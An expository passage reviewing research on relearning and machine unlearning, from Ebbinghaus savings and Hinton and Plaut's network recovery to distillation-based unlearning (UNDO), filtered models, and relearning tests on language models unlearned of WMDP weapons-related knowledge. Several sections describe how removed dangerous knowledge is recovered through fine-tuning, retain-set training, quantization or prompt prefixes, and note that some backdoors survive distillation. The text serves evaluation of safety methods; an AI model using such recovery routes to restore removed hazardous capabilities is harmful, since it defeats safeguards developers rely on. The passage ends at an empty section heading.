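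Researchers cannot randomly assign children to adoption, so Plantinga and colleagues simulated it by training speech-recognition networks on one language and then switching them abruptly to another. After a switch from German to French, accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, about the same as with shuffled input (25.4%). The switched networks relearned their first language 14% faster than networks never trained on it learned it. They were also faster than networks first trained on a related language, so familiarity with similar sounds does not explain the whole advantage.

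Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, used a stricter control on a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Zhou invented facts that each linked a made-up entity to one of eight possible answers, and gave copies of the model different histories. One copy learned the fact. A control copy saw the same entity and the same answer as often as the first copy did, but never together. A third copy learned a wrong answer to the same question. All the copies then trained on the same stream of new facts, which weakened what they had learned. Finally, Zhou taught each copy the correct fact.

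Over the first 16 updates of relearning, the odds of the right answer grew by a factor about 1.2 times larger in the copies that had once known it than in the controls. The copies with the wrong answer had no advantage over the controls, so practice with the question was not the cause. Relearning took about 18% fewer updates than learning facts that the model had never been trained on in any form. However, the forgetting was only partial, and before relearning began, the odds of the right answer were still about 1.5 times higher in the copies that had learned it. Zhou found that the advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this head start, but this is weaker evidence than a comparison between models that start with equal odds.

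The size of a saving is harder to interpret than its existence. Suppose that every repetition adds the same amount to the strength of a memory, and that a fraction f of the strength survives the delay. Relearning must then replace the missing 1 − f, so savings equal f, however strong the memory was at first. Murre and Chessa derive this result and find that Ebbinghaus's data fit the assumption. Ebbinghaus took 1,270 seconds to learn a set of lists he had not studied the day before, and 454 seconds to relearn a set he had repeated 64 times. The times for intermediate numbers of repetitions lie close to a straight line.

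The rate at which a network learns usually changes during training. In a linear network (one whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs) that learns a single item, each gradient step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error. Suppose the fraction is one half, the error starts at 1, and forgetting later brings it back to 1/4. If learning stops at an error of 1/16, the first learning takes four steps and relearning takes two, a saving of 50%. If it stops at 1/256, the first learning takes eight steps and relearning takes six, a saving of 25%. For a given stopping point, the current error alone determines how many steps remain, so a tester who can measure the error precisely learns nothing more by retraining. Retraining can reveal more than the current error does when the same weights store many items.

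### Items that return without rehearsal

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) trained a small network to pair 100 random strings of ten 0s and 1s with 100 other random strings. After 1,300 passes through the list, it had learned every pair. They then trained it on five new pairs for 400 passes, which damaged its recall of the old ones. Finally, they retrained it on only 50 of the original 100 pairs. Early in retraining, the other 50 improved almost as much as the retrained pairs. The effect persisted when they retrained only 10 pairs and tested the other 90. Because the pairs were random, the network could not have inferred the omitted pairs from a rule. Researchers later adapted this design to test whether language models had lost facts that someone had tried to remove.

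Hinton and Plaut wanted to restore old knowledge temporarily. They gave each connection a slow weight for lasting knowledge and a fast weight that shrank by 1% after every update. During retraining, the fast weights cancelled the damage from learning the new pairs. Knowledge of the new pairs would return as the fast weights faded. Their analysis of the recovery applies equally to networks with one weight per connection.

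This happens because the network stores each pair across many weights, so a step that repairs one pair also moves weights that the others use. Hinton and Plaut calculated the size of the effect for a network without a hidden layer. When inputs consist of random 0s and 1s, a small step on one item improves another item, on average, by a quarter as much as a step on that other item would. Count the improvement from a step on the item itself as 1 unit. If 50 items are in the retraining set, an untouched item gains 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 units, while an item in the set gains 1 unit from its own training and 49 × 0.25 from the rest, or 13.25. The untouched item therefore improves 0.94 times as much as a retrained one, which agreed with their simulations of such networks. For a retraining set of 10, the same formula gives 0.77. The benefit shrinks as retraining continues.

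### A linear example

James Stone and Peter Jupp call this effect free-lunch learning, and their 2007 paper of that name analyses it in linear networks. A network with two weights is enough to show how it works. Item 1 has the input (1, 0) and item 2 has the input (0.6, 0.8). The network learns both perfectly. Forgetting then adds a random amount a to the first weight and b to the second, where a and b are uncorrelated and have mean zero and equal variance. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each be +1 or −1 with equal probability.

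The squared error on item 2 is now (0.6a + 0.8b)². Relearning item 1 changes only the first weight, because the second part of that item's input is 0. This removes a and leaves b unchanged, so the error on item 2 becomes (0.8b)², or 0.64.

| Forgetting | Error on item 2 before | Error on item 2 after relearning item 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a and b have the same sign | 1.96 | 0.64 |
| a and b have opposite signs | 0.04 | 0.64 |
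| Average | 1.00 | 0.64 |

Relearning item 1 cuts the expected error on item 2 to 64% of its former value, without any retraining on item 2. This is an average, and relearning can also increase the error. If the two displacements have opposite signs and nearly cancel for item 2, removing one of them makes the error larger. If forgetting is equally likely to push the weights in any direction, relearning helps in about 61% of directions. In general, the expected error falls to 1 − c² of its former value, where c is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs, here 0.6. If item 2's input were (0, 1), perpendicular to item 1's, c would be zero and the error would be b² both before and after relearning.

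Stone and Jupp extend this to any number of weights under three conditions: the network is linear, forgetting displaces the weights with every direction equally likely, and there are no more items than weights. They prove that relearning some items then helps the others more often than not. For random inputs, the expected gain for each untouched item is

(n₂/n²) × E‖x‖² × E‖v‖²

Here n is the number of weights, n₂ is the number of relearned items, ‖x‖ is the length of an input and ‖v‖ is the length of the displacement. The expected error on an item before relearning is E‖x‖² × E‖v‖² / n. Relearning removes a share n₂/n of this error because each relearned item corrects the displacement along one of n directions. Relearning 50 items halves the expected error on the other items in a network with 100 weights but reduces it by only 5% in a network with 1,000. If the relearned and untouched sets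 both grow in proportion to the network, the probability of a gain approaches 1, provided the lengths of the inputs do not vary too much.

### The same recovery without the same past

A tester can't conclude from the improvement on item 2 that the network had once learned it. Another network that has never seen either item could happen to have starting weights that are off by the same a and b. The two networks would then have the same microstate, so training on item 1 would change them identically. Averaged over the same displacements, the error on item 2 would again fall to 64%.

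Hinton and Plaut came close to this point in their own analysis. They had first thought that recovery required a starting point near the solution, then realized that the distance made no difference to their argument. It required only that the starting points be scattered evenly around the solution. Learning followed by random damage produces such a scatter, whereas an untrained network normally starts somewhere unrelated to the solution. To see how much this matters, let the correct outputs for the two items be independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected errors on item 2 are then:

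| Network | Before | After training on item 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned both items, then random displacement with variance 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Never trained, both weights zero | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| Never trained, random weights with variance 4 | 5.00 | 3.92 |
| Learned both items, then both weights halved | 0.25 | 0.34 |

The first two networks start with the same expected error, but one improves while the zero-weight control gets worse. This difference is good evidence that the improving network had learned earlier. The third network had no earlier training either, yet its error falls by 22%, because training on item 1 removes a large random weight that distorted the output for both items. Without a control, a tester could easily mistake this for a recovered memory. Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, use "recovery" only for gains that depend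 on the original learning, and call other gains "generalization".

Another control is to train the network on something new after it has forgotten. Harvey and Stone (1996) showed that training on most new, unrelated sets of items can also improve imperfect recall of old ones. Suppose forgetting displaces the weights with variance 4, so that the expected error on item 2 is 4. Teaching the network a new random answer to the input (1, 0) reduces this error to 3.28, while relearning the old answer instead reduces it to 2.56. Only the extra reduction of 0.72 depends on the old answer. Stone and Jupp prove that, under their conditions, new items never help more on average than relearned ones.

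The last network in the table learned both items, yet training it on item 1 makes item 2 worse by 36%, the same as in the network with zero weights. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, prove that this happens in general when forgetting shrinks all the weights towards zero by the same proportion. A failure to recover is therefore poor evidence that a network never learned something, unless the tester knows how forgetting would have changed the weights.

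The evidence from people is mixed. In a 2001 experiment by Stone, Hunkin and Hornby, people learned the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard, forgot some of them, and relearned a portion. Their memory of the other positions also improved, and by more than in a control condition with new learning. Not every study has found such recovery, and in experiments on word lists, showing people part of a list often makes the rest harder to recall. Stone and Jupp suggest that differences in materials and procedures may explain the disagreement. It is also unknown whether forgetting happens because the connections between brain cells drift at random, which would favour recovery, or because they fade, which would work against it.

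## Models with matched outputs that relearn at different speeds

In Zhou's experiment, the copies that had once learned a fact began relearning with a head start over the controls. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) removed nearly all of that head start by training a network that knew Korean until its predictions almost matched those of a network that had never seen Korean. When they then taught both networks Korean, the first learned it much faster.

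### Copying an oracle

The experiment starts with two networks of the same design, each with 100 million weights. The reference model was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The oracle model was trained only on the English, which makes English the retain set and Korean the forget set.

Lee and colleagues then trained the reference model to copy the oracle. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

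D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Here p(x) is the oracle's probability for token x, q(x) is the copy's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero only if the two agree on every token. If the oracle gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.51 when the copy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.02 when it gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Training one network to reproduce another's outputs in this way is called distillation, and the copy is called the student.

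Half of the text used for copying was Korean, so the student had to reproduce the oracle's poor predictions about Korean as well as its better ones about English. The divergence fell to nearly zero. It also did so for a second student, which started from random weights and copied the same oracle on the same mixture of text.

For the relearning test, Lee and colleagues trained the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps. Those steps used about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean in the reference model's original training. They repeated the test at ten learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.001. Every five steps, they measured each network and compared the best results that any learning rate had produced so far. With only one learning rate, a network could seem slow because that rate did not suit it.

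| Network | Starting weights | Earlier training on Korean | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | random | none | slow |
| Random student | random | only copied the oracle's guesses | slow, close to the oracle |
| Reference student | the reference model's | a billion tokens, then copied the oracle's guesses | fast |

Lee and colleagues report these results as curves, not as a single ratio of speeds. The order was the same at every learning rate and in a second experiment with networks of about 300 million weights, where the retain set was addition and subtraction and the forget set was multiplication and division.

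The team's blog post, *Distillation robustifies unlearning*, reports that even the oracle reached 50% on the forget set in the arithmetic experiment under the most effective relearning. The multiplication problems used only whole numbers from 1 to 20, so there were only 400 products to learn. Reaching 50% therefore doesn't by itself indicate earlier training.

### What the two students isolate

Of the network experiments so far, this one is most like the comparison of samples A and B, the two magnets with the same magnetization and opposite microstates. Most unlearning studies match models on a few test scores, but this one matches them on the probability of every possible next token, on both the forget set and the retain set. Kim's edited and unedited copies matched just as closely, but they had learned from the same data. Lee and colleagues' networks differed in the part of their history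 that the test was meant to detect.

The random student is a control for two other explanations. Copying an oracle might make a network easier to retrain, or training on Korean text might help even if the network learns only to predict it badly. Both students had the same teacher and text, so either effect should have sped up the random student too. In a later post, *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, lead author Lee calls oracle matching the key experiment. Lee's explanation is that the reference student starts from weights that already encode Korean, and fine-tuning only has to reconnect them to the output.

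The team calls the result a path-dependent inductive bias. An inductive bias is a tendency to learn some things more easily than others, and here it depends on how the network reached its present outputs.

However, the students differed at the start in more than their knowledge of Korean. The reference student had trained on two billion tokens before it began copying, and the random student on none. Longer training may change how quickly a network learns anything, for example by altering the balance between paired weight matrices, which Kim studied. The oracle had trained on a billion tokens and was still slow, so training length is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A third student that first learned English and Japanese would show how much of the advantage is specific to Korean. Plantinga and colleagues used a similar related-language control.

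The networks were also very small by current standards, and the forget set made up half of the reference model's original training text. Dangerous knowledge would normally be a far smaller share of a real model's training data, and might leave a weaker trace. The networks' outputs were matched only on English and Korean text of the kind used for copying, so they might already have differed on other inputs. The relearning test used the forget set itself, so it taught Korean as well as testing for it. The oracle shows how much a model with no earlier training in Korean learns from the same text, but a test that withholds the facts in question avoids the problem, as the next section describes.

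### Distillation as a way to leave a past behind

The random student's slow relearning suggested a way to make unlearning last. A developer who wants to remove knowledge from a model normally has no oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues distilled an ordinary unlearned model into a student with random weights.

They tried three unlearning methods. GradDiff raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. MaxEnt trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on text from the forget set. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's internal activity on such text in a random direction. MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the 12.45 expected from a uniform guess over the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. GradDiff raised the loss on Korean above 30, far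 worse than a uniform guess. A loss that high requires giving the correct tokens extremely low probabilities, so it doesn't resemble the loss of a model that simply doesn't know Korean.

All three kinds of unlearned model relearned quickly. Their distilled students relearned more slowly, some almost as slowly as the oracle. The weakest student was distilled from an RMU model on arithmetic. That teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher, and had also lost more of its addition and subtraction ability.

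A student can also learn information that its teacher no longer displays. The team once unlearned a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees and distilled the result, but the student quickly relearned about trees. The teacher's probabilities on other text may have carried the information. In one of the team's examples, a model has learned that a company has data centres in two cities. Given a harmless sentence about one city, the model assigns some probability to the name of the other, and a student that copies those probabilities learns both locations. Distillation therefore removes only information that the teacher's outputs do not carry, and some backdoors also survive it.

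Full distillation took about as many training steps as the original training. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model's weights only partly and then used the undamaged version as a teacher to repair them. They call this method UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). The damage follows the formula

θ(damaged) = (1 − α) θ(unlearned) + αβN

where θ stands for the weights, N is a fresh set of random starting weights, α sets how much of the old network to discard, and β scales the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the student starts from scratch. Suppose α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, a weight is 0.5 and its random counterpart is 0.2. The damaged weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2, or 0.212. At this setting, the noise contributes very little and nearly all of the damage comes from shrinking the weights towards zero. Stone and Jupp found that the same kind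 of shrinkage prevents untrained items from recovering in a linear network, although UNDO adds a repair stage and a test on the forget set itself.

Lee and colleagues repaired each damaged model until it regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or had completed one pass through the original training data. On their robustness scale, a model scores 0% if it relearns as well as the unlearned model and 100% if it relearns as poorly as the oracle. More heavily damaged models were more robust but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the oracle using 60–80% of the compute needed to train from scratch, and needed labels on only 0.01% of the training data.

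One reader of the blog post was disappointed that even 50% robustness took about 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch. The reader had hoped for near-perfect results at 1%, and expected that noise aimed at the right weights could achieve them. The team agreed that targeted noise was promising, and added that developers already distill many models to make them cheaper to run. For those models, unlearning the teacher first would take little extra compute.

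UNDO was less successful on Gemma-2-2B, a public model with about 2 billion weights. The forget set came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which tests knowledge related to biological and other weapons. The team's budget limited the repair to 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the model's original training data. They measured the repair with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

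| Damage (α) | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

They therefore used α = 0.25, at which UNDO slowed relearning but balanced robustness and general ability only about as well as competing methods. They attribute this lack of advantage to the short repair, which is plausible, since repair at α = 0.6 had required about 35% of the original data in the language experiment and 20% in the arithmetic one. But they did not test whether a longer repair would have been enough for Gemma.

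In the later post, Lee goes further and doubts that any method can remove knowledge robustly with little compute. Lee argues that a network stores a capability in weights that also support many others, so removing it means rebuilding much of the network. On this view, heavy damage is necessary for lasting removal but does not guarantee it. The oracle-matching result supports part of this argument by showing that the old weights can remain usable even when a model's outputs appear to match the oracle's. It does not rule out a low-compute method that changes the weights in some other way.

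### Filtered models as controls

Training an oracle with 100 million weights takes little compute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did something similar with 6.9 billion weights. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered text and the others on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The simplest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A more selective version passed flagged documents to a second model for review. Filtering used less than 1% of the total computation, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

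O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best models given safeguards after ordinary training. Earlier safeguards of that kind had usually failed within a few hundred steps. They released the models, so other researchers can use them as controls for unlearning methods without paying for the training.

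These controls are less exact than Lee and colleagues' oracle. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, so the filtered models also missed a lot of harmless biology. They may relearn slowly partly because they lack the background that makes the dangerous material easier to learn. A filter can also miss relevant documents, which would make a control relearn too quickly. The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so they lacked stored knowledge rather than the ability to apply it.

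*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) shows how much the choice of control matters when comparing an unlearned model with one that never learned the material. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained without the relevant documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens to learn the material as a model unlearned with RMU needed to relearn it. The ratio was 3 for a model that received the relevant tokens as input but was never trained to predict them, and 13 for a model whose training text lacked those tokens. The unlearned model was faster in every comparison, as expected, and the gap grew with model size. RMU does not try to match a filtered model's outputs, so these results compare different kinds of training and are not a larger version of oracle matching.

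Unlearned models can also relearn more slowly than an oracle. *UNO* (2025) tested networks that generate images, giving each 20 examples of a forgotten class and 50 training steps. Every unlearned network then produced fewer images of the forgotten class than the retrained oracle did on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but more on CelebA, a collection of faces. Each result comes from a single run, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. Still, a network that relearns more slowly than the oracle is also distinguishable from one that never saw the data, and the cause may be an obstacle to relearning that unlearning left behind.

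### Recovery from retained data alone

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (*From Dormant to Deleted*, 2025) recovered forgotten answers without showing the network any forgotten examples. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They chose 500 training pictures of aeroplanes as the forget set and applied various unlearning methods. As a control, they retrained the network from scratch without those pictures.

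A network will usually classify a typical picture of an aeroplane correctly even if it has never seen that picture, so the test cannot distinguish it from a network that has seen the picture. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore chose unusual aeroplanes, and the retrained control recognized a little under half of them.

Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on the forget set to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned each network on the retain set alone. The control's accuracy on the forget set stayed near 50%, but accuracy rose to nearly 100% in networks unlearned with three of the methods. One was random relabelling, which trains a network to give random answers for the pictures in the forget set. The other two were SCRUB, which pushes the network's outputs on those pictures away from what they were before, and circuit breakers, which do the same to its internal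 activity.

When the forget set instead contained unusual pictures from all ten classes, the control's accuracy stayed very low, and many of the unlearned networks again reached nearly 100%. The fine-tuning data contained none of the forgotten pictures, so it could not have re-taught them directly. If it had taught the networks something general about aeroplanes, the control should have improved too. Similarly, in Hinton and Plaut's experiment, retraining on some pairs restored others.

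The recovery was somewhat weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with test pictures that the network had never trained on. Familiar pictures therefore seem to produce more recovery than new ones of the same kind.

They also tried quantization, which rounds each weight to fewer digits. Other researchers had found that rounding alone can restore unlearned knowledge in language models. In these image classifiers, it restored nothing before the rounding became so coarse that the network broke down. A tester who used only quantization would have missed knowledge that fine-tuning revealed.

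### Distance between weights

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that the vulnerable networks had hardly moved from their original weights. They measured the movement with the L2 distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance extended to millions of weights:

distance = √ Σ (original weight − new weight)²

The networks that recovered most easily had weights that had moved only a short way from the originals, and those that had moved further generally resisted relearning better. To test whether distance was a cause, Siddiqui and colleagues used two methods. One added random noise to all the weights and then repaired the network on the retain set, much as in UNDO. The other directly rewarded distance from the original weights during unlearning. Both made networks much more resistant than earlier methods had, but they also lowered accuracy on new pictures, and the most resistant networks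 were generally the least accurate.

A second measure was less reliable. Siddiqui and colleagues measured accuracy along the straight line from the original weights to the new ones. Accuracy collapsed midway for the retrained control but not for SCRUB, which suggests that SCRUB's solution was a slight variation on the old one. But when they trained a network to have such a collapse, it stayed fairly close to the original weights and resisted relearning less well than the networks that had moved far.

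Distance cannot be the whole explanation, since Kim's edits to paired matrices change the weights while leaving the function the same. A developer could use such edits to put a network far from its original weights without removing anything. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a different predictor for language models, based on how training on the forget set and training on the retain set are aligned. The slopes of the loss show why alignment matters. Let g_F be the gradient of the loss on the forget set and g_R the gradient on the retain set. A small step with learning rate η then changes the loss on the forget set by approximately

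−η g_F · g_R for a step on the retain set, and −η ‖g_F‖² for a step on the forget set.

If the two gradients are perpendicular, training on the retain set does not affect the forgotten material, just as relearning item 1 does nothing for a perpendicular item 2. Training on the forget set can still bring it back quickly. *Distance Is Not Enough* reports this pattern in some models, which seemed robust when fine-tuned on retained data but recovered most of the forgotten content when the fine-tuning also included the forget set. That mixture recovered the most content for every unlearning method. A model that passes Siddiqui and colleagues' retain-only test could therefore still contain the material it seems to have forgotten.

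### Tests on larger language models in 2026

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) has since found fast relearning in a public language model with around 8 billion weights, Llama-3.1-8B. The study applied a relearning test to 11 unlearned versions of the model. Accuracy on the WMDP questions rose by 27 percentage points for the RMU version and by 30 for a variant of RMU. The study also measured how much unlearning had changed each version's internal structure for the forgotten topic. Versions with larger changes tended to recover more in the relearning test, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly).

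This may not contradict the finding that networks which move further recover less, because the two results use different measures of both change and recovery. TRIAGE measures recovery as the rise in accuracy after unlearning, so a version that never forgot anything has nothing to regain and scores near zero. Such versions also showed almost no structural change, which pushes the correlation upwards. With only 11 versions, the correlation is suggestive at best. Some versions resisted relearning because unlearning had damaged them generally, so a tester should check that a model can still learn other things before taking slow relearning as a sign that the knowledge is gone.

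Better unlearning methods can reduce how much a model relearns. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes targeting the directions in which a model's internal activity varies least, called minor components. Adding this to two existing methods lowered accuracy after relearning on all three datasets tested. A rival approach that makes the model less sensitive to small weight changes gave inconsistent results, and Lee and colleagues had also found that it became less effective under longer relearning.

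The strength of the perturbation limits what such improvements can show. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) took models that had been through several well-known unlearning methods, fine-tuned them on WMDP's biology material, and found that no method prevented relearning once the search covered enough learning rates. A model that had never been taught the material would eventually learn it too, so this is stronger evidence about safety than about hidden knowledge. Lee and colleagues also found that the type of perturbation matters. One method, RepNoise, held up fairly well against ordinary fine-tuning on WMDP but was much more vulnerable when they first shrank and perturbed the weights by 5%.

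## Recovering removed facts by retraining on other facts

Relearning speed is hard to interpret without a baseline, because fine-tuning on the forget set can also teach the answers afresh. Lee and colleagues had an oracle for comparison, but nobody has trained one for most large language models. Developers can also manipulate the speed. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add up a model's excess error during relearning and propose an unlearning method meant to maximize this total. A model that relearns slowly after this may have lost the information, or it may just have become hard to train.

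Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, addressed the missing baseline by testing models only on facts left out of the retraining.

### Retraining on four fifths and testing on the rest

Deeb and Roger start from a definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has fully removed the answer if

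I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only if the two are independent. To picture this, imagine training a model many times, half the time on texts that give 1948 and half the time on texts that give 1949, and unlearning the date each time. If removal is complete, nobody can do better than guess from the final weights which texts a model had read.

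This definition concerns the microstate, so meeting it takes more than the matching outputs that Lee and colleagues' reference student achieved. It applies only to facts that a model cannot infer from other knowledge. For example, general knowledge rules out a founding date in the Middle Ages but does not rule out 1949.

Nobody can compute this quantity directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a retraining test:

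1. Collect facts that are independent, so that knowing all but one of them does not help anyone guess the last.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Split them at random into five parts and fine-tune the unlearned model on four.
4. Test the model on the fifth part.

If the weights no longer contain the tested facts, training on the others should not help the model recall them. If unlearning has only suppressed facts of this kind, the training may undo the suppression and restore the tested facts too. Hinton and Plaut's network similarly recovered pairs omitted from retraining, an effect that Stone and Jupp later analysed as free-lunch learning. Because the facts are independent, a tester can also retrain on hundreds of them without giving away the answers to the rest. If the facts overlapped, the tester would have to stop after a few.

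Deeb and Roger used four sets of facts, each with five parts of 157 questions. They retrained on four parts, or 628 questions, and tested on the fifth. One set contained the dates of major twentieth-century events. For another, they sorted the subjects of MMLU into ten categories that share little information, retrained on four, tested on one and used the other five as the retain set. The third came from WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. They removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill, which left 785 of 3,260 questions. The last set paired made-up names with random birth years. No model could already know these pairings, so they first fine-tuned the model on them.

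Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and three unlearning methods. Lee and colleagues also used two of these, gradient difference (called GradDiff in the previous section) and RMU. The third, random incorrect answer, trains the model on a false statement for each wrong option of a question. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. They used plain sentences for unlearning but four-option questions for retraining and testing, so that success would not depend on one wording.

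### Recovery rates in 2024

The main measure was the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

Both accuracies are for the facts left out of the retraining. Retraining the original model too is a useful precaution, because practice with the question format can raise any model's score.

Even if the facts have been completely removed, a model that guesses on four-option questions gets about 25% right. If the original model scores 70%, the recovery rate is then 25/70, or 36%, rather than zero. Subtracting 25 points from both scores before dividing would make the recovery rate for guessing zero and lower a recovery rate of 88% to 81%.

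For facts learned in pretraining, the main stage of training on large amounts of text, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method. Even when Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, retraining recovered most of the forgotten dates of events. The need to protect other abilities therefore does not explain why the facts survived. Retraining also recovered facts removed with RepNoise, a method designed to make fine-tuning harder, after a wider search over learning rates and training lengths.

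The birthdays gave a different result, and they are also the only set with a control that had never learned the facts.

| Model | Birthdays after retraining on other birthdays |
|---|---|
| Never taught the birthdays | at most 31.2% correct |
| Taught them, then unlearned with RMU | high recovery rate |
| Taught them, then unlearned with gradient difference or random incorrect answer | recovery rate below 35% |
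| Taught them, then trained to withhold them while the early layers stayed fixed | 83% correct, up from 35% |

The control's 31.2% is the best result from several attempts, which is probably part of why it exceeds 25%. If the original model scored 95%, the control's recovery rate would be 33%, so a rate below 35% is about what a model that had never learned the birthdays would get. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. They warn that evaluations using newly taught facts may overestimate how well unlearning works on older knowledge, although they had only one set of such facts.

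The last row of the table reports a harder test. Retraining might undo a general habit of withholding birthdays but fail if the model withholds only particular people's birthdays. To create the second case, Deeb and Roger taught the model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until accuracy reached 98%. They then froze those layers and trained only the second half to unlearn the birthdays, with other people's birthdays as the retain set. The resulting model answered 35% of the forgotten questions and 82% of the retained ones. The information must still have been in the frozen layers, and retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

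This makes the low recovery with gradient difference more informative, since it shows that the test can detect birthdays that are present but suppressed. But low recovery does not prove that the birthdays were gone. Deeb and Roger point out that if unlearning suppressed each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might leave the others suppressed.

The result was also sensitive to small errors in the data. An early version of the birthday set accidentally included a few names more than once, with different birth years, and retraining on it did recover the forgotten birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods, gradient difference and random incorrect answer, reversing the conclusion for both. It is unclear why a few duplicates mattered so much.

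### Does the test teach what it looks for?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found a similar problem in TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a popular benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The researchers wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each invented author. They then fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model that was released before TOFU existed and so had never seen it, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, even though the training questions were supposed to be unrelated to them. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could mistake it for the recovery of removed facts.

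Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to spurious correlations in the benchmark. These might include links between an author's name and birthplace, or differences in how right and wrong options are worded. Fine-tuning may also have taught a small model how to answer multiple-choice questions. If questions about the same author appeared on both sides of the split, that overlap could also explain some of the gain. Any of these would make the test unreliable.

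Feng and colleagues raise the same objection to tests that search for a prompt instead of changing the weights. In one experiment, they trained a copy of a small model on the answers to WMDP's biology questions and used the copy to find a prefix for the questions. Adding the prefix raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, although nobody had trained that model on the answers. They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge. However, their search used only seven questions, so the prefix may instead have helped the model use knowledge it already had.

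The way a tester scores the answers can also change the conclusion. The tester can check which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability, or compare the probabilities of the answer texts. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models, accuracy returned to the original level by the letter score but not by the text score. The difference was especially large for negative preference optimization (NPO), a method that penalizes a model for giving the forgotten answers more probability than a reference model does. Relearning also tended to need fewer examples when its data had the same format as the unlearning data.

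Feng and colleagues propose two principles for future tests. The first, minimal information injection, is that a test should add as little information to the model as possible. The second, downstream task awareness, is that a test should cover the ways people will use the model, including free-form answers. They also recommend that testers state how much information their method can inject. A later section describes a way to measure this in bits.

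To check whether retraining teaches the removed facts rather than recovering them, Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never been taught the facts, but this control covers only the birthdays. After retraining on four fifths of the birthdays, that model scored at most 31.2% on the rest, so the retraining did not teach them. Historical dates have no such control, because any capable language model has read about them. The questions about those dates were carefully selected to make leakage less likely, but the leakage was not measured.

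Deeb and Roger only partly answer the objection about format. They changed the format between unlearning and retraining, but they always tested with multiple-choice questions. This limits what we can infer from their results about how a restored model would behave in use. It matters less for whether information remains, because a model with no information about independent facts cannot pick the right letter more often than chance. A failed test is harder to interpret, since the model might have succeeded in another format.

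Feng and colleagues also suggest measuring the adversarial compression ratio, which is the length of a text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. If a five-token prompt produces a ten-token answer, the ratio is 2, and the model must have supplied much of the answer itself. On 100 biology questions from WMDP, the median ratio was 2.50 for the original model, 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU. A high ratio is strong evidence that the information is present, but a language model can complete a common phrase from a short prompt without having memorized any particular text, so this measure also needs a control.

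### What harmless data restores

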